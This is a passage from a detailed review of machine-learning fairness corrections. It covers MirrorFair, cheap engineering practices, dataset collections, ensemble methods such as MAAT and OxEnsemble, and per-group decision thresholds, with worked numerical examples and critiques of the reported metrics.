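The pattern is not strictly zero-sum, although the researchers call it that. With adversarial debiasing, the advantaged group's selection rate fell by 2.6 points, while the disadvantaged group's rose by only 0.6. Extra selections also don't always benefit the people selected. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate rose in 61 percent of cases, and in lending, for example, a false positive is a loan to someone who will default.

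The same pattern appeared when the researchers divided people by two attributes at once, such as sex and race. The least favoured of the four resulting groups gained in 57 of 84 cases and the most favoured lost in 41. The second most favoured group gained in 23 cases and lost in 25.

The researchers used MirrorFair to test whether a correction could help one group without taking anything from the other. MirrorFair trains one model on the original data and another on a copy with altered protected attributes, then combines their predictions. The researchers used the combined predictions only for the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with using MirrorFair for everyone, accuracy was no different in 28 of 32 cases, higher in two and lower in two. The gap in selection rates was larger in 16 cases, because the advantaged group no longer lost anything,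 and smaller in one.

This arrangement requires more favourable decisions overall. It raised the total selection rate by 3.3 percentage points over the original model, compared with 2.3 points for ordinary MirrorFair. A lender may have room to approve one more applicant in every 100, but an employer with a fixed number of vacancies cannot hire more people. The accuracy comparison is also between two corrected models, so it does not show how much accuracy either one loses relative to the original model.

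The team also tried a cruder method, lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off until both groups had the same selection rate. This was much less accurate, scoring below MirrorFair in 24 of the 32 cases.

### Cheaper engineering practices

Specialised corrections can be hard to fit into existing software, and developers often avoid them. In *Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board* (2025), Parziale, Voria and colleagues therefore tested steps that many developers already know, such as filling in missing values, keeping only the most informative features, and duplicating records with the rarer label. The study covers 5,940 experiments on five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit.

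The practice that most often improved fairness was one they call mutation testing, which alters the input data, for example by adding random noise. On COMPAS data with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, the average gap between races in recall and false positive rate was 0.07 with this practice and between 0.15 and 0.25 with the others. On Adult data with logistic regression, the effect depended heavily on the attribute. Adding noise gave the smallest gap between men and women of any practice, 0.10, but by far the largest between racial groups, 0.35, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for the other practices. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study by the same team, had already found that the effect of such practices varies between datasets.

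Noise can also narrow a gap in the way that random replacement does, by making the model less informative about everyone. To compare gains with costs, Parziale and colleagues calculated a ratio:

cost-effectiveness = (old performance − new performance) / (new gap − old gap)

This ratio is hard to interpret because the best and worst outcomes can get the same score. If accuracy rises by 2 points and the gap narrows by 4, the ratio is (−2) / (−4), or 0.5. If accuracy falls by 2 points and the gap widens by 4, it is 2 / 4, which is also 0.5. The ratio also becomes enormous when the gap hardly changes, because the denominator is close to zero. For one type of model on Adult, duplicating records gave a ratio of −158.8 for race, which could come from a small loss of accuracy divided by a tiny change in the gap. Parziale and colleagues advise caution and recommend looking at the two changes separately.

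Their strongest result for clustering, which groups similar people without using labels, has a related weakness. Rescaling every feature to a range from 0 to 1 reduced one measure of unfairness on Adult to about 1, compared with 6,023 when the researchers removed records instead. That measure is a distance calculated from the features. Some features in Adult run into the thousands, so rescaling them reduces the distance even if everyone stays in the same cluster. A second measure also improved, so rescaling may not explain the whole effect, but the first comparison is weak evidence of greater fairness.

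These practices are easy to try, and a developer may want some of them for other reasons, but the study does not support choosing one as a general fairness correction.

### Testing on more datasets

According to a count that Chen and colleagues cite in their 17-method study, 90 percent of fairness papers use at most three datasets. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, tried to widen the choice with FairGround, which combines 44 datasets with software that prepares them consistently. The datasets range from 118 to more than 3.2 million records, and nearly 60 percent come from the United States.

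The team combined the datasets with different protected attributes to make 136 test cases. For each case, they trained an uncorrected logistic regression and seven corrected models on five random splits, or 5,440 models in total. Many corrections changed performance or fairness by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where the changes were larger, better fairness often came with worse predictions.

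Rankings also varied across datasets here. Learning Fair Representations often ranked well but sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Adversarial debiasing also tended to rank well, though it often had a sharp trade-off between fairness and performance. To find out why results varied, Simson and colleagues trained further models to predict each method's effect from a dataset's properties. How well the other features predict the protected attribute mattered for all the methods when the researchers measured fairness by equalized odds. Differences in base rates mattered a great deal for some methods and hardly at all for others. A developer can measure both properties before choosing a correction, but the study does not provide a rule for using them to choose.

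Settings can change the rankings as well. *Different Horses for Different Courses* reports that the fairness of several methods varied considerably with their settings and the random numbers used in training, so a comparison under one set of conditions can favour some methods unfairly. Chen and colleagues used default settings for their simpler models in the 17-method study. Repeating the experiments 50 times reduced the effect of chance but would not correct for poorly chosen settings.

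### Problems in the standard data

The most popular datasets have faults that repeating the experiments cannot fix. Simson and colleagues list contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes among the known problems of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. German Credit combines sex and marital status in one column, which gives the same code to single men and to women who are not single, so researchers cannot reliably recover a person's sex from it. Both studies by Chen and colleagues nevertheless include German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute, among their eight tasks. A method that narrows the gap on that task may be narrowing it between two groups that do not correspond to men and women.

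A better collection of datasets would still not replace tests on working systems. Chen and colleagues wanted to include deployed software in the 17-method comparison but could not, because companies and public bodies seldom release the code and data. Hort and colleagues warn that results from public datasets may not carry over to real applications. For example, a loan officer may overrule the model, or the applicants may differ from the people in the training data.

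Adult has a more basic limitation, because its predictions do not lead to any decision. Suppose a woman earned $40,000 and a reweighed model predicts that she earned more than $50,000. The test counts this as the same error however the prediction might be used. If a lender used it to decide how much she could afford to borrow, she could end up with a debt she cannot repay. But if an employer used it to set her salary, and she earned $40,000 only because past employers had underpaid women, the prediction might be closer to what she should have been paid.

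## Combining several models

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models into one. Developers usually build ensembles, such as random forests, for accuracy. Some researchers also build them for fairness, either by giving the models different aims or by correcting each model before combining them.

Combining models helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each classify 70 percent of people correctly, their errors are independent, and the majority decides. All three are right in 0.7³, or 34.3 percent, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1 percent. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. If the three models always agree, the vote changes nothing. If each is right only 40 percent of the time and their errors are still independent, the majority is less accurate than a single model, at 35.2 percent. An ensemble can therefore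 raise accuracy for one group of people and leave it unchanged or lower it for another.

Combining models cannot correct an error that they all share. If the training records understate women's incomes, every model trained on them will tend to underestimate those incomes, and so will the average of the models' predictions.

### One model for each goal

*MAAT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) combines a performance model with a fairness model. The performance model is trained as usual on the original data. The fairness model is trained on a smaller dataset, from which the researchers removed records until both groups had the favourable label equally often.

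They remove *a* people with the favourable label from the advantaged group and *b* people with the unfavourable label from the disadvantaged group, because they expect most of the wrong labels to be there. Two equations determine the numbers. Here are 1,000 people in roughly the proportions of the Adult census data:

| | High income | Lower income | Total | Share with high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
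| Men | 214 | 476 | 690 | 31% |
| Women | 34 | 276 | 310 | 11% |

One equation makes the shares with high income equal:

(214 − *a*) / (690 − *a*) = 34 / (310 − *b*)

The other keeps the ratio of men to women as it was:

(690 − *a*) / (310 − *b*) = 690 / 310

Multiplying both sides of the first equation by (690 − *a*) gives 214 − *a* = 34 × (690 − *a*) / (310 − *b*). The right-hand side equals 34 × 690 / 310, or 75.7, by the second equation. So *a* is about 138 and *b* is about 62. The remaining data contain 76 high earners among 552 men and 34 among 248 women, close to 13.7 percent in both groups.

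The procedure picks the 138 men and 62 women at random, so it does not find the people whose labels are wrong. It also lowers the overall share of high earners from 24.8 to 13.7 percent, whereas reweighing leaves that share unchanged. The fairness model therefore closes the gap mostly by predicting high income for fewer men.

MAAT averages the two models' probabilities to make a decision. If the performance model gives a man a 60 percent chance of high income and the fairness model gives him 34 percent, the average is 47 percent, so MAAT predicts lower income.

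Chen and colleagues tested MAAT and five other corrections on seven tasks against the Fairea baseline, which narrows the gap by replacing predictions at random. MAAT beat the baseline in 92.2 percent of cases, while the other corrections beat it in 33.3 to 80.0 percent. Some of the figures for the other corrections are doubtful. For example, the paper gives 69.8 percent for Fairway in one place and 61.7 percent in another. But the figure for reweighing, the strongest of the five, is 80.0 percent in both places, so the discrepancy does not affect MAAT's lead of 12 points.

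| | Fairness significantly better | Performance significantly worse | Beats the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAAT | 96.8% | 44.8% | 92.2% |
| Fairness model alone | 81.0% | 65.7% | 79.0% |
| Reweighing | 87.3% | 42.9% | 80.0% |

The tables report how often MAAT reduced performance but not by how many points. It improved fairness more often than reweighing did and reduced performance about as often.

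Surprisingly, combining the fairness model with an uncorrected model improved fairness more often than using the fairness model alone, possibly because the fairness model overcorrects. Chen and colleagues count a gap in either direction as unfair, so a model that replaces an advantage for men with an equal advantage for women shows no improvement.

Developers can also weight the two models differently. Equal weights did best overall, but for sex in the Adult data the best mix gave the performance model 80 percent of the weight and beat the baseline in 99.7 percent of cases. A mix dominated by the performance model changes few predictions, so it can beat the baseline by losing almost no accuracy, even if much of the gap remains.

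When there are several protected attributes, MAAT adds a fairness model for each and averages the outputs of all its models. When the researchers corrected for sex and race together, MAAT beat the baseline in 96.5 percent of cases, compared with 50.2 percent for Fair-SMOTE.

### Many versions of one network

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several neural networks that have the same design and training data. The networks differ only through chance, for example in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. The ensemble is meant to improve accuracy, and its training takes no account of groups of people.

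Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, found that such ensembles help most on the groups where a single network is least accurate. In most of their experiments, each group was a set of classes, which are the picture categories a network has to tell apart. On CIFAR100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, they compared the ten classes that one network recognised best with the ten it recognised worst. With one network design, an ensemble of 20 raised accuracy on the worst ten from 50.7 to 58.3 percent, and on the best ten from 92.4 to 93.5 percent. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept rising with up to 50.

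Some of this difference may come from how the researchers chose the classes. A network's ten worst classes depend partly on chance during training, so a different network would probably do better on them too.

Ko and colleagues also tested a protected attribute, using the celebrity photographs in CelebA. The task was to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people in the dataset are men. An ensemble of 20 networks raised overall accuracy from 92.0 to 94.0 percent, and accuracy for men from 9.4 to 21.8 percent. The figures for men must refer to blond men, because a network that was wrong about most men could not be 92 percent accurate overall. The gain is large, but the ensemble still failed to recognise nearly four in five blond men. Ko and colleagues concluded that fairness emerges naturally from ensembles, and recommended using as many networks as possible.

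Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained 1,000 networks of five designs and compared ensembles of ten with single networks on 15 tasks. The networks predicted the age, sex or race of people in two face-photo datasets, FairFace and UTKFace, or identified chest X-rays without signs of disease in the CheXpert dataset. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, when an ensemble replaced a single network. For the X-rays, the accuracy column gives AUC.

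| Dataset and prediction | Groups compared | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace: age | Men, women | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| FairFace: age | White, other | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| FairFace: sex | Younger, older | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| FairFace: race | Younger, older | +1.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| UTKFace: race | Younger, older | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| CheXpert: no disease | Younger, older | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.8 |

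The ensembles were more accurate on every task, but their effect on the gaps varied. The largest changes made the gaps wider, mostly on tasks where single networks already treated the groups differently. In the FairFace age task, the networks classified people as under 40 or as 40 and over, and the gap in selection rates between men and women was already 17 points for a single network. Any real age difference between the men and women in the photographs would contribute to that gap, but the gap in recall, which compares only people with the same true label, also grew.

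### Why some groups gain more

Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the uneven effect to predictive diversity, meaning how much the networks' probabilities differ from one another. For one person, it is

diversity = log(average probability of the true label) − average of log(probability of the true label)

If two networks both give the true label a probability of 0.6, the two terms are equal and diversity is zero. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.3, the average probability is still 0.6, but diversity is about 0.14. A group with higher average diversity has more to gain from combining networks, because the networks disagree about more of its members. Diversity differed substantially between groups on the tasks where an ensemble changed the gaps, and was nearly the same between groups on the others.

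To test this explanation, the researchers trained networks to tell T-shirts from shirts. In the disadvantaged group, each input was a picture of a garment next to random noise. In the advantaged group, they gradually replaced the noise with a second picture of the same type of garment. Networks could then rely on either picture or both, so they differed more from one another.

| Share of the second picture in the mix | Change in accuracy from ensembling | Change in recall gap |
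|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.5 points | −0.4 points |
| 20% | +1.7 points | +1.4 points |
| 40% | +2.5 points | +3.7 points |
| 100% | +3.0 points | +5.5 points |

This is better evidence than the comparison between tasks, because the researchers controlled what differed between the groups. But a second picture also gives the networks more information about the garment, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of diversity.

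Ko and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They measured how often two networks gave different answers and found more disagreement on the classes with the lowest accuracy. Whether an ensemble narrows or widens a gap between groups therefore seems to depend on which group the networks disagree about more. In Ko's experiments they disagreed more about the group on which a single network performed poorly, while in Schweighofer's they sometimes disagreed more about the group on which it already performed better.

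### Accuracy gaps and selection gaps

The two studies also measured different things. Ko and colleagues compared accuracy in each group, while Schweighofer and colleagues compared selection rates, recall and false positive rates. The same ensemble can look harmless by one measure and harmful by the other. Suppose half of the men and half of the women have the outcome, and an ensemble replaces a single network:

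| | Recall | False positive rate | Selection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, men | 80% | 30% | 55% | 75% |
| Single network, women | 80% | 30% | 55% | 75% |
| Ensemble, men | 90% | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Ensemble, women | 80% | 10% | 45% | 85% |

Accuracy rises by ten points for both sexes, so it remains equal, but the ensemble creates a ten-point gap in recall and another in selection rates. Something similar happened in the FairFace age task, where men's recall rose while women's stayed the same, and women's false positive rate fell by more than men's.

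*Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (Claucich, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) helps to show how much the measure matters. Claucich and colleagues compared men and women, as Schweighofer and colleagues did, but measured accuracy, as Ko and colleagues did. On CelebA and CheXpert, ensembles of up to 20 networks improved accuracy for both sexes, usually more for the sex with lower accuracy. Ko's result can therefore hold for groups of people as well as classes of pictures, at least when researchers measure accuracy. Claucich and colleagues had also balanced their datasets so that the outcome was equally common in both sexes.

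Their X-ray results do not support the advice to use as many networks as possible. When men made up 40 percent of the training data, a single network was less accurate for women. Ensembling raised accuracy for women so much that it overtook accuracy for men. The gap was smallest with three networks, and adding more raised accuracy for both sexes but widened the gap in women's favor.

The team also used artificial data to study which mix of men and women makes the best training set. When they made the task harder for women by randomly flipping some of the women's labels, accuracy and equality were both best when women were the majority of the training set, not when there were equal numbers of men and women. Extra examples help against random errors because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. They would help much less if the records consistently understated women's outcomes, as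 in the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues.

### Repairing an ensemble afterwards

Schweighofer and colleagues first tried to reduce the gaps by giving some networks more weight than others, but found no reliable way to choose the weights. Setting a separate decision threshold for each group worked better. In the FairFace age task, they chose thresholds meant to bring the ensemble's gap in selection rates down to that of a single network. The gap fell from 19.4 to 17.6 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 81.6 to 81.8 percent.

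Larger corrections also reduced accuracy very little. When the task was to guess sex, the researchers aimed to reduce the gap in recall between younger and older people to 5 points. The ensemble's gap fell from 10.7 to 5.4 points and its accuracy stayed at 91.3 percent. Single networks needed a similar correction, which lowered their accuracy from 89.9 to 89.7 percent. The ensemble's main advantage here was its higher accuracy before correction.

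Thresholds have more effect on an ensemble because its probabilities are better calibrated. A single network tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 changes few decisions. Averaging the probabilities from several networks produces more values in between. However, thresholds chosen on one dataset may not suit another. The researchers chose thresholds on FairFace and also used them on UTKFace, where the gaps stayed above the 5-point target.

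### Small medical datasets

Choosing thresholds also requires data that the model did not see in training, and a hospital may have very few pictures of ill patients from a small group. Holding some back for the correction leaves fewer for training. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026) avoids this choice by using an ensemble. It divides the data into parts and trains each member without one part, which it uses to correct that member. Each member holds back a different part, so the ensemble still trains on every picture.

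Each member estimates both the disease and the patient's group from the picture. The correction combines these estimates into one score, with weights that maximize accuracy while meeting a fairness requirement, such as recall of at least 70 percent in every group. It resembles Menon and Williamson's rule, which shifts the threshold according to a person's estimated group. Because the correction also uses an estimated group, it does not need the patient's recorded group when the model is in use. The 21 members then vote.

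Rystrøm and colleagues prove that the vote preserves a minimum recall under a condition they call competence. Roughly, among ill patients in each group, large majorities of members must be right more often than wrong. If the members' errors are independent, recall above 50 percent is enough, just as voting raises accuracy with three models that are each 70 percent accurate but lowers it with three that are each 40 percent accurate. Real members share most of their training data, so their errors are not independent and the required recall may be higher.

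A developer must also allow for chance. To be confident of at least 50 percent recall on new patients, the developer has to require a higher figure on the held-back data:

required recall = 0.5 + ½ × *z* × √(1/*m* + 1/*n*)

Here *m* and *n* are the numbers of ill patients from the smallest group in the held-back data and the test data, and *z* is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. With 30 such patients in each dataset, the required recall is about 71 percent.

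Equal recall is harder to guarantee than minimum recall, because the vote may help one group more than another. But if every group starts above an acceptable minimum, any gap this creates comes from one group doing better than required. Rystrøm and colleagues consider that less worrying than levelling down.

They tested the method on pictures of skin conditions, skin lesions and eyes. For the two skin datasets, they calculated the best accuracy available at each minimum recall from 50 to 100 percent and averaged the results. On Fitzpatrick17k, where the smallest group had only 60 positive examples, OxEnsemble scored 67.7 percent. An ordinary ensemble scored 57.0 percent, an ensemble with adjusted thresholds 58.9 percent and a single uncorrected model 51.3 percent. The advantage was much smaller on HAM10000, where OxEnsemble scored 71.1 percent and the other two ensembles scored 69.2 and 69.8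 percent.

In detecting glaucoma from the eye pictures, OxEnsemble reduced the gap in recall between racial groups from 6 points with an ordinary ensemble to under 5, while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Adjusting the thresholds of an ordinary ensemble had worked well on FairFace, but on this small medical dataset it left a gap of more than 11 points.

### Choosing members and counting votes

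Many ensembles in everyday use work on tables of records and combine simpler models. In *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022) studied ensembles that users of Kaggle, a data-science competition website, had built for four datasets. They report a total of 168, but the models they list for each dataset add up to 121. They used default models where Kaggle had too few.

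XGBoost had the best combination of accuracy and fairness overall. It builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors made by earlier ones. On Adult, XGBoost models were typically 87 percent accurate, with an 8-point gap in recall between men and women. AdaBoost, an older method of the same kind, was 86 percent accurate with a 15-point gap. Gohar and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the depth of the trees. By default, AdaBoost's trees split people on one feature, while XGBoost's can split them up to six times in a row. When sex is among the most informative features, a shallow tree depends on it more.

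Their clearest example of this is a dataset of Titanic passengers, where the task is to predict who survived. Women survived far more often than men, so a large gap between their selection rates in this task is not evidence of unfair treatment.

The way an ensemble counts votes can matter as much as its members. One Kaggle ensemble for Adult combined four models:

| | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in recall |
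|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 83% | 14 points | 14 points |
| Majority vote | 81% | 7 points | 3 points |

One of the four models, a decision tree, gave only probabilities of 0 or 1, while the others gave less extreme values. Suppose the tree gives a person a probability of 1 and the others give 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. The average is 0.51, so averaging produces the same prediction as the tree, but a majority vote goes against it by three to one. The tree also treated men and women less equally than the other models did, so averaging increased the gap in selection rates. The majority vote halved the gap and lowered accuracy by two points. This was better than randomly replacing half of the predictions, which would leave accuracy at about 79 percent. In some other ensembles, averaging was the fairer method.

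This may also explain a weakness of MAAT. When Chen and colleagues used a decision tree or naive Bayes as the performance model, MAAT beat the baseline in only 54.6 and 35.3 percent of cases, compared with more than 96 percent for three other model types. They attribute this to the lower accuracy of decision trees and naive Bayes. But both also often give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which would let them outweigh the fairness model when the two models' outputs are averaged.

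Choosing fair members does not guarantee a fair ensemble. Gohar and colleagues examined a nine-model ensemble for German Credit and found that removing two of its members reduced the gap in selection rates from 20 to 15 percentage points, even though both were fair when tested alone. The dataset is small and its records of sex are unreliable, so the exact figures mean little, but developers still need to test the ensemble as well as its members.

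### Stability and cost

Combining models can also make results less dependent on chance. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* found this for models trained on the COMPAS data. Fairness corrections can increase the dependence on chance. According to *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, a fairness requirement can raise the number of different models that reach the same accuracy and level of fairness. Two such models may disagree about a loan applicant, whose result then depends on which one the lender happened to train. The study found that combining models counteracts this effect.

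Ensembles can also make group measures more stable, but often with a drawback. In *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues combined eight corrections with four types of ensemble on 13 datasets. The table shows their results for bagging, which trains each model on a different random sample of the records. A higher fairness score means more equal selection rates, and a higher volatility score means that fairness varied more between runs. The two scores use different scales.

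| What the correction changes | Fairness, single model | Fairness, bagging | Volatility, single model | Volatility, bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Training data | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Training procedure | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Outputs | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Bagging made every type of correction more stable and slightly to moderately less fair on average. The other types of ensemble had less consistent effects. Voting, for example, cut the fairness score of corrected training procedures from 0.87 to 0.40 without making them more stable.

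Feffer and colleagues used these results to recommend a starting point for each of four kinds of dataset, grouped by size and by how unequal the outcomes were. Their first choice was a single corrected model for three of the four kinds when the goal was the most equal selection rates, and an ensemble for all four when the goal was the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A developer who mainly wants a smaller gap in selection rates should therefore try a simple correction first, and add more models if the corrected one is too inaccurate or varies too much between training runs.

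The extra computation depends on the design. Schweighofer's networks took about three hours each to train, so an ensemble of ten takes about 30 hours and needs ten times as much computation per prediction. OxEnsemble avoids most of this because its members share the part of the network that processes the picture. On a graphics processor, it took 5.8 milliseconds per picture, compared with 5.4 for a single model. MAAT needs little extra computation for tables of records because it adds only one model for each protected attribute. Fifty runs on Adult took 77 seconds, while Fairway took more than an hour and a half.

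For a hospital with few pictures of ill patients from a minority group, OxEnsemble's gains on Fitzpatrick17k would easily justify an extra 0.4 milliseconds. The case for combining models is weaker for a lender with tens of thousands of records, because reweighing needs only one model and reduced performance about as often as MAAT did.

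## Separate decision thresholds on US census data

The simplest correction is to train the most accurate model available and then choose a separate cut-off score for each group. A large test on US census records found that more elaborate methods did no better. Many researchers had assumed that separate cut-offs were crude and had designed the elaborate methods to improve on them.

### Moving one cut-off

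Suppose a lender's model gives calibrated scores to 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 people in each group would repay.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If a bad loan and a wrongly refused loan count equally, the most accurate rule approves everyone with a score above 0.5. The lender then approves 40 of the 50 good borrowers in group A but only 32 of the 50 in group B. To equalise recall, it can lower group B's cut-off to 0.3. This adds 20 loans, 8 to people who repay and 12 to people who default. The change corrects 8 errors but makes 12 new ones, so accuracy falls from 77 to 75 percent.

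Equalized odds is harder to satisfy, because the lower cut-off also raises group B's false positive rate from 16 to 40 percent. Each cut-off determines both a group's recall and its false positive rate, and in this example no two cut-offs give both groups the same pair of rates unless the lender approves everybody or nobody. The lender can still match the rates by keeping the cut-off of 0.5 and approving only 40 of the 50 people in group A who have a score of 0.8, chosen at random. On average 32 of those 40 repay and 8 default, the same as in group B.

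| Rule | Recall, A | Recall, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Errors among 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 80% | 64% | 20% | 16% | 46 |
| Equal recall | 80% | 80% | 20% | 40% | 50 |
| Equalized odds | 64% | 64% | 16% | 16% | 52 |

The lottery levels down, because it turns away eight good borrowers in group A and helps nobody in group B. Hardt and colleagues showed that this problem is general. Under exact equalized odds, recall at any given false positive rate can be no higher than the score allows in the group for which it works worst. Equal recall alone does not require a lottery if scores vary smoothly.

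Developers can avoid most of this by accepting a small gap. Equalized odds with slack *r* requires, for people with the same label *y* in any two groups *a* and *b*,

P(selected | label *y*, group *a*) − P(selected | label *y*, group *b*) ≤ *r*

With *r* = 0, the rates must match exactly. With *r* = 0.16, the lender's single cut-off already passes, because its largest gap is 16 points, in recall.

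### Eleven thousand models

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compared separate thresholds with other corrections on six datasets. Five come from the 2018 American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau, and have between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. The tasks are to predict income, employment, commuting time, health insurance coverage and whether a person has moved house. The income task is a modern and much larger version of Adult. The sixth is a medical survey with 49,075 records, used to predict high use of health care. Race was the protected attribute in all six.

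The researchers trained four standard types of model, both on their own and with five pre-processing and in-processing methods. Not every method works with every type, so there were 20 combinations. They trained each combination 50 times with randomly chosen settings, which gave 1,000 models per test. They ran each census task once with the four largest racial groups and once with only white and Black people. Adding the medical survey made 11 tests and 11,000 models.

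In each test, they picked the model with the most accurate scores, ignoring fairness, and set its group thresholds for many values of *r*. They chose both on validation records and measured the results on separate test records. At every size of gap, the adjusted model's trade-off between accuracy and fairness matched or beat those of all the other models, within the margin of error.

Learning Fair Representations narrowed the gaps but greatly reduced accuracy, as it had in the 17-method comparison. Of the remaining methods, two in-processing methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM, did best. Exponentiated gradient took at least ten times as long to train as an ordinary model, while calculating the best thresholds usually took a few seconds.

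On three of the five census tasks with four racial groups, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods may benefit from the extra computation they use, and they cite research in which fairness constraints improved learning from noisy labels. A developer who tried only ordinary models might therefore miss out on a little accuracy, but the thresholds would still close the gap.

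### Unprocessing

Earlier comparisons had often favoured the elaborate methods, which Cruz and Hardt attribute to two mistakes. One is comparing corrections that leave different gaps. Suppose a model trained for fairness is 78 percent accurate with a 6-point gap, and an ordinary model with adjusted thresholds is 76 percent accurate with no gap. These accuracies are not directly comparable, because the first model met an easier requirement. With thresholds that also allow a 6-point gap, the ordinary model might reach 79 percent.

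The other mistake is to compare methods that start from models of different quality. If researchers apply a new fairness method to a gradient boosting model, such as XGBoost, but adjust the thresholds of a weaker logistic regression, the new method may win only because it started with better scores.

Unprocessing removes both problems. The researchers take a model trained for fairness, keep its scores, and choose new group thresholds that maximise accuracy with no limit on the gap. The resulting accuracy shows how good the underlying scores are. If the 78 percent model rises to 80 percent and the ordinary model is at 81, the ordinary model has the better scores. They can then set thresholds on either model for any gap and compare the two at the same *r*.

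The first mistake may explain why a separate cut-off did worse than MirrorFair in the test by Chen and colleagues. The cut-off had to close the gap completely, while MirrorFair could leave part of it open. *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* similarly argues, more broadly, that researchers who relied on sub-optimal corrections could not identify the best available trade-offs.

### The accuracy cost at different levels of slack

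In slides for a conference talk, Cruz and Hardt (2024) gave the accuracy of one model under three requirements. *Achieving equalized odds on real-world ACS data (ACSIncome)*, socialfoundations' demonstration of their software, uses a random forest on the census income task, with four racial groups. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in recall or false positive rate.

| Example | Requirement | Accuracy | Gap |
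|---|---|---|---|
| Conference talk | None | 80.1% | 44 points |
| Conference talk | *r* = 0.05 | 79.9% | 5 points |
| Conference talk | *r* = 0 | 77.6% | 0 |
| Random forest | None | 80.2% | 35.5 points |
| Random forest | *r* = 0.05 | 79.9% | 8.1 points |

In the first example, closing the gap from 44 to 5 points lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and closing the last 5 points lowered it by another 2.3, more than ten times as much. Exact equality lowers accuracy so much because it can force a developer to randomise some decisions in every group but one. In an example in the original paper, a slack of 0.05 made randomisation unnecessary.

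The random forest's gap on new people was 8.1 points, although the developers had set the thresholds for a gap of 5. On the records that they used to set the thresholds, the rates were as follows:

| | White | Black | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 259,521 | 29,518 | 19,386 | 12,570 |
| Recall | 70.2% | 65.2% | 70.2% | 65.2% |
| False positive rate | 14.6% | 12.8% | 10.3% | 14.8% |

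Chance differences between the two sets of records probably account for some of the overshoot, since the smaller groups have few people with high incomes. A developer who needs a gap below 5 points on new people should aim for a gap smaller than that when setting the thresholds.

The initial gap also depends heavily on which groups the developer compares. For the most accurate model on the income task, it was 38 points among four racial groups but 16 points between white and Black people alone. On two of the other census tasks, the gap between white and Black people was below 1 point before any correction, so those tests provide little evidence of how well a correction works. In socialfoundations' *Example usage of error-parity with other fairness-constrained classifiers*, an ordinary model trained on Adult was 87.0 percent accurate with a gap of 6.7 points between men and women. Exponentiated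 gradient narrowed the gap to 5.0 points and lowered accuracy to 86.7 percent.

A small loss of accuracy can still cost a lot of money. Hardt and colleagues analyzed 301,536 credit scores from 2003, assuming that lending to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would repay.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
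| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Maximum profit required a separate cut-off for each racial group, at the score where 82 percent of that group did not default. The fairness rules in this table require exact equality, and the credit scores predicted default less well for minority groups, so equalized odds made the lender treat white applicants as if it had equally poor information about them. The census results suggest that equalized odds would have cost the lender much less if small departures from equality had been allowed, but Hardt and colleagues did not test this.

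### When thresholds fail

The success of the method depends on the scores. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a score equals each person's true probability of the outcome, given the features and the group, then no correction of any kind can beat the best thresholds on that score. For an imperfect score, they proved a limit on the loss:

expected loss ≤ lowest possible loss under equalized odds + 2√2 × *d*

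Here *d* measures how far the score is from the ideal one. It is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, groups and labels, between the shares of people whom the two scores place above the cut-off. If *d* is 0.01, separate thresholds cause at most 2.8 more errors per 100 people than the best possible correction.

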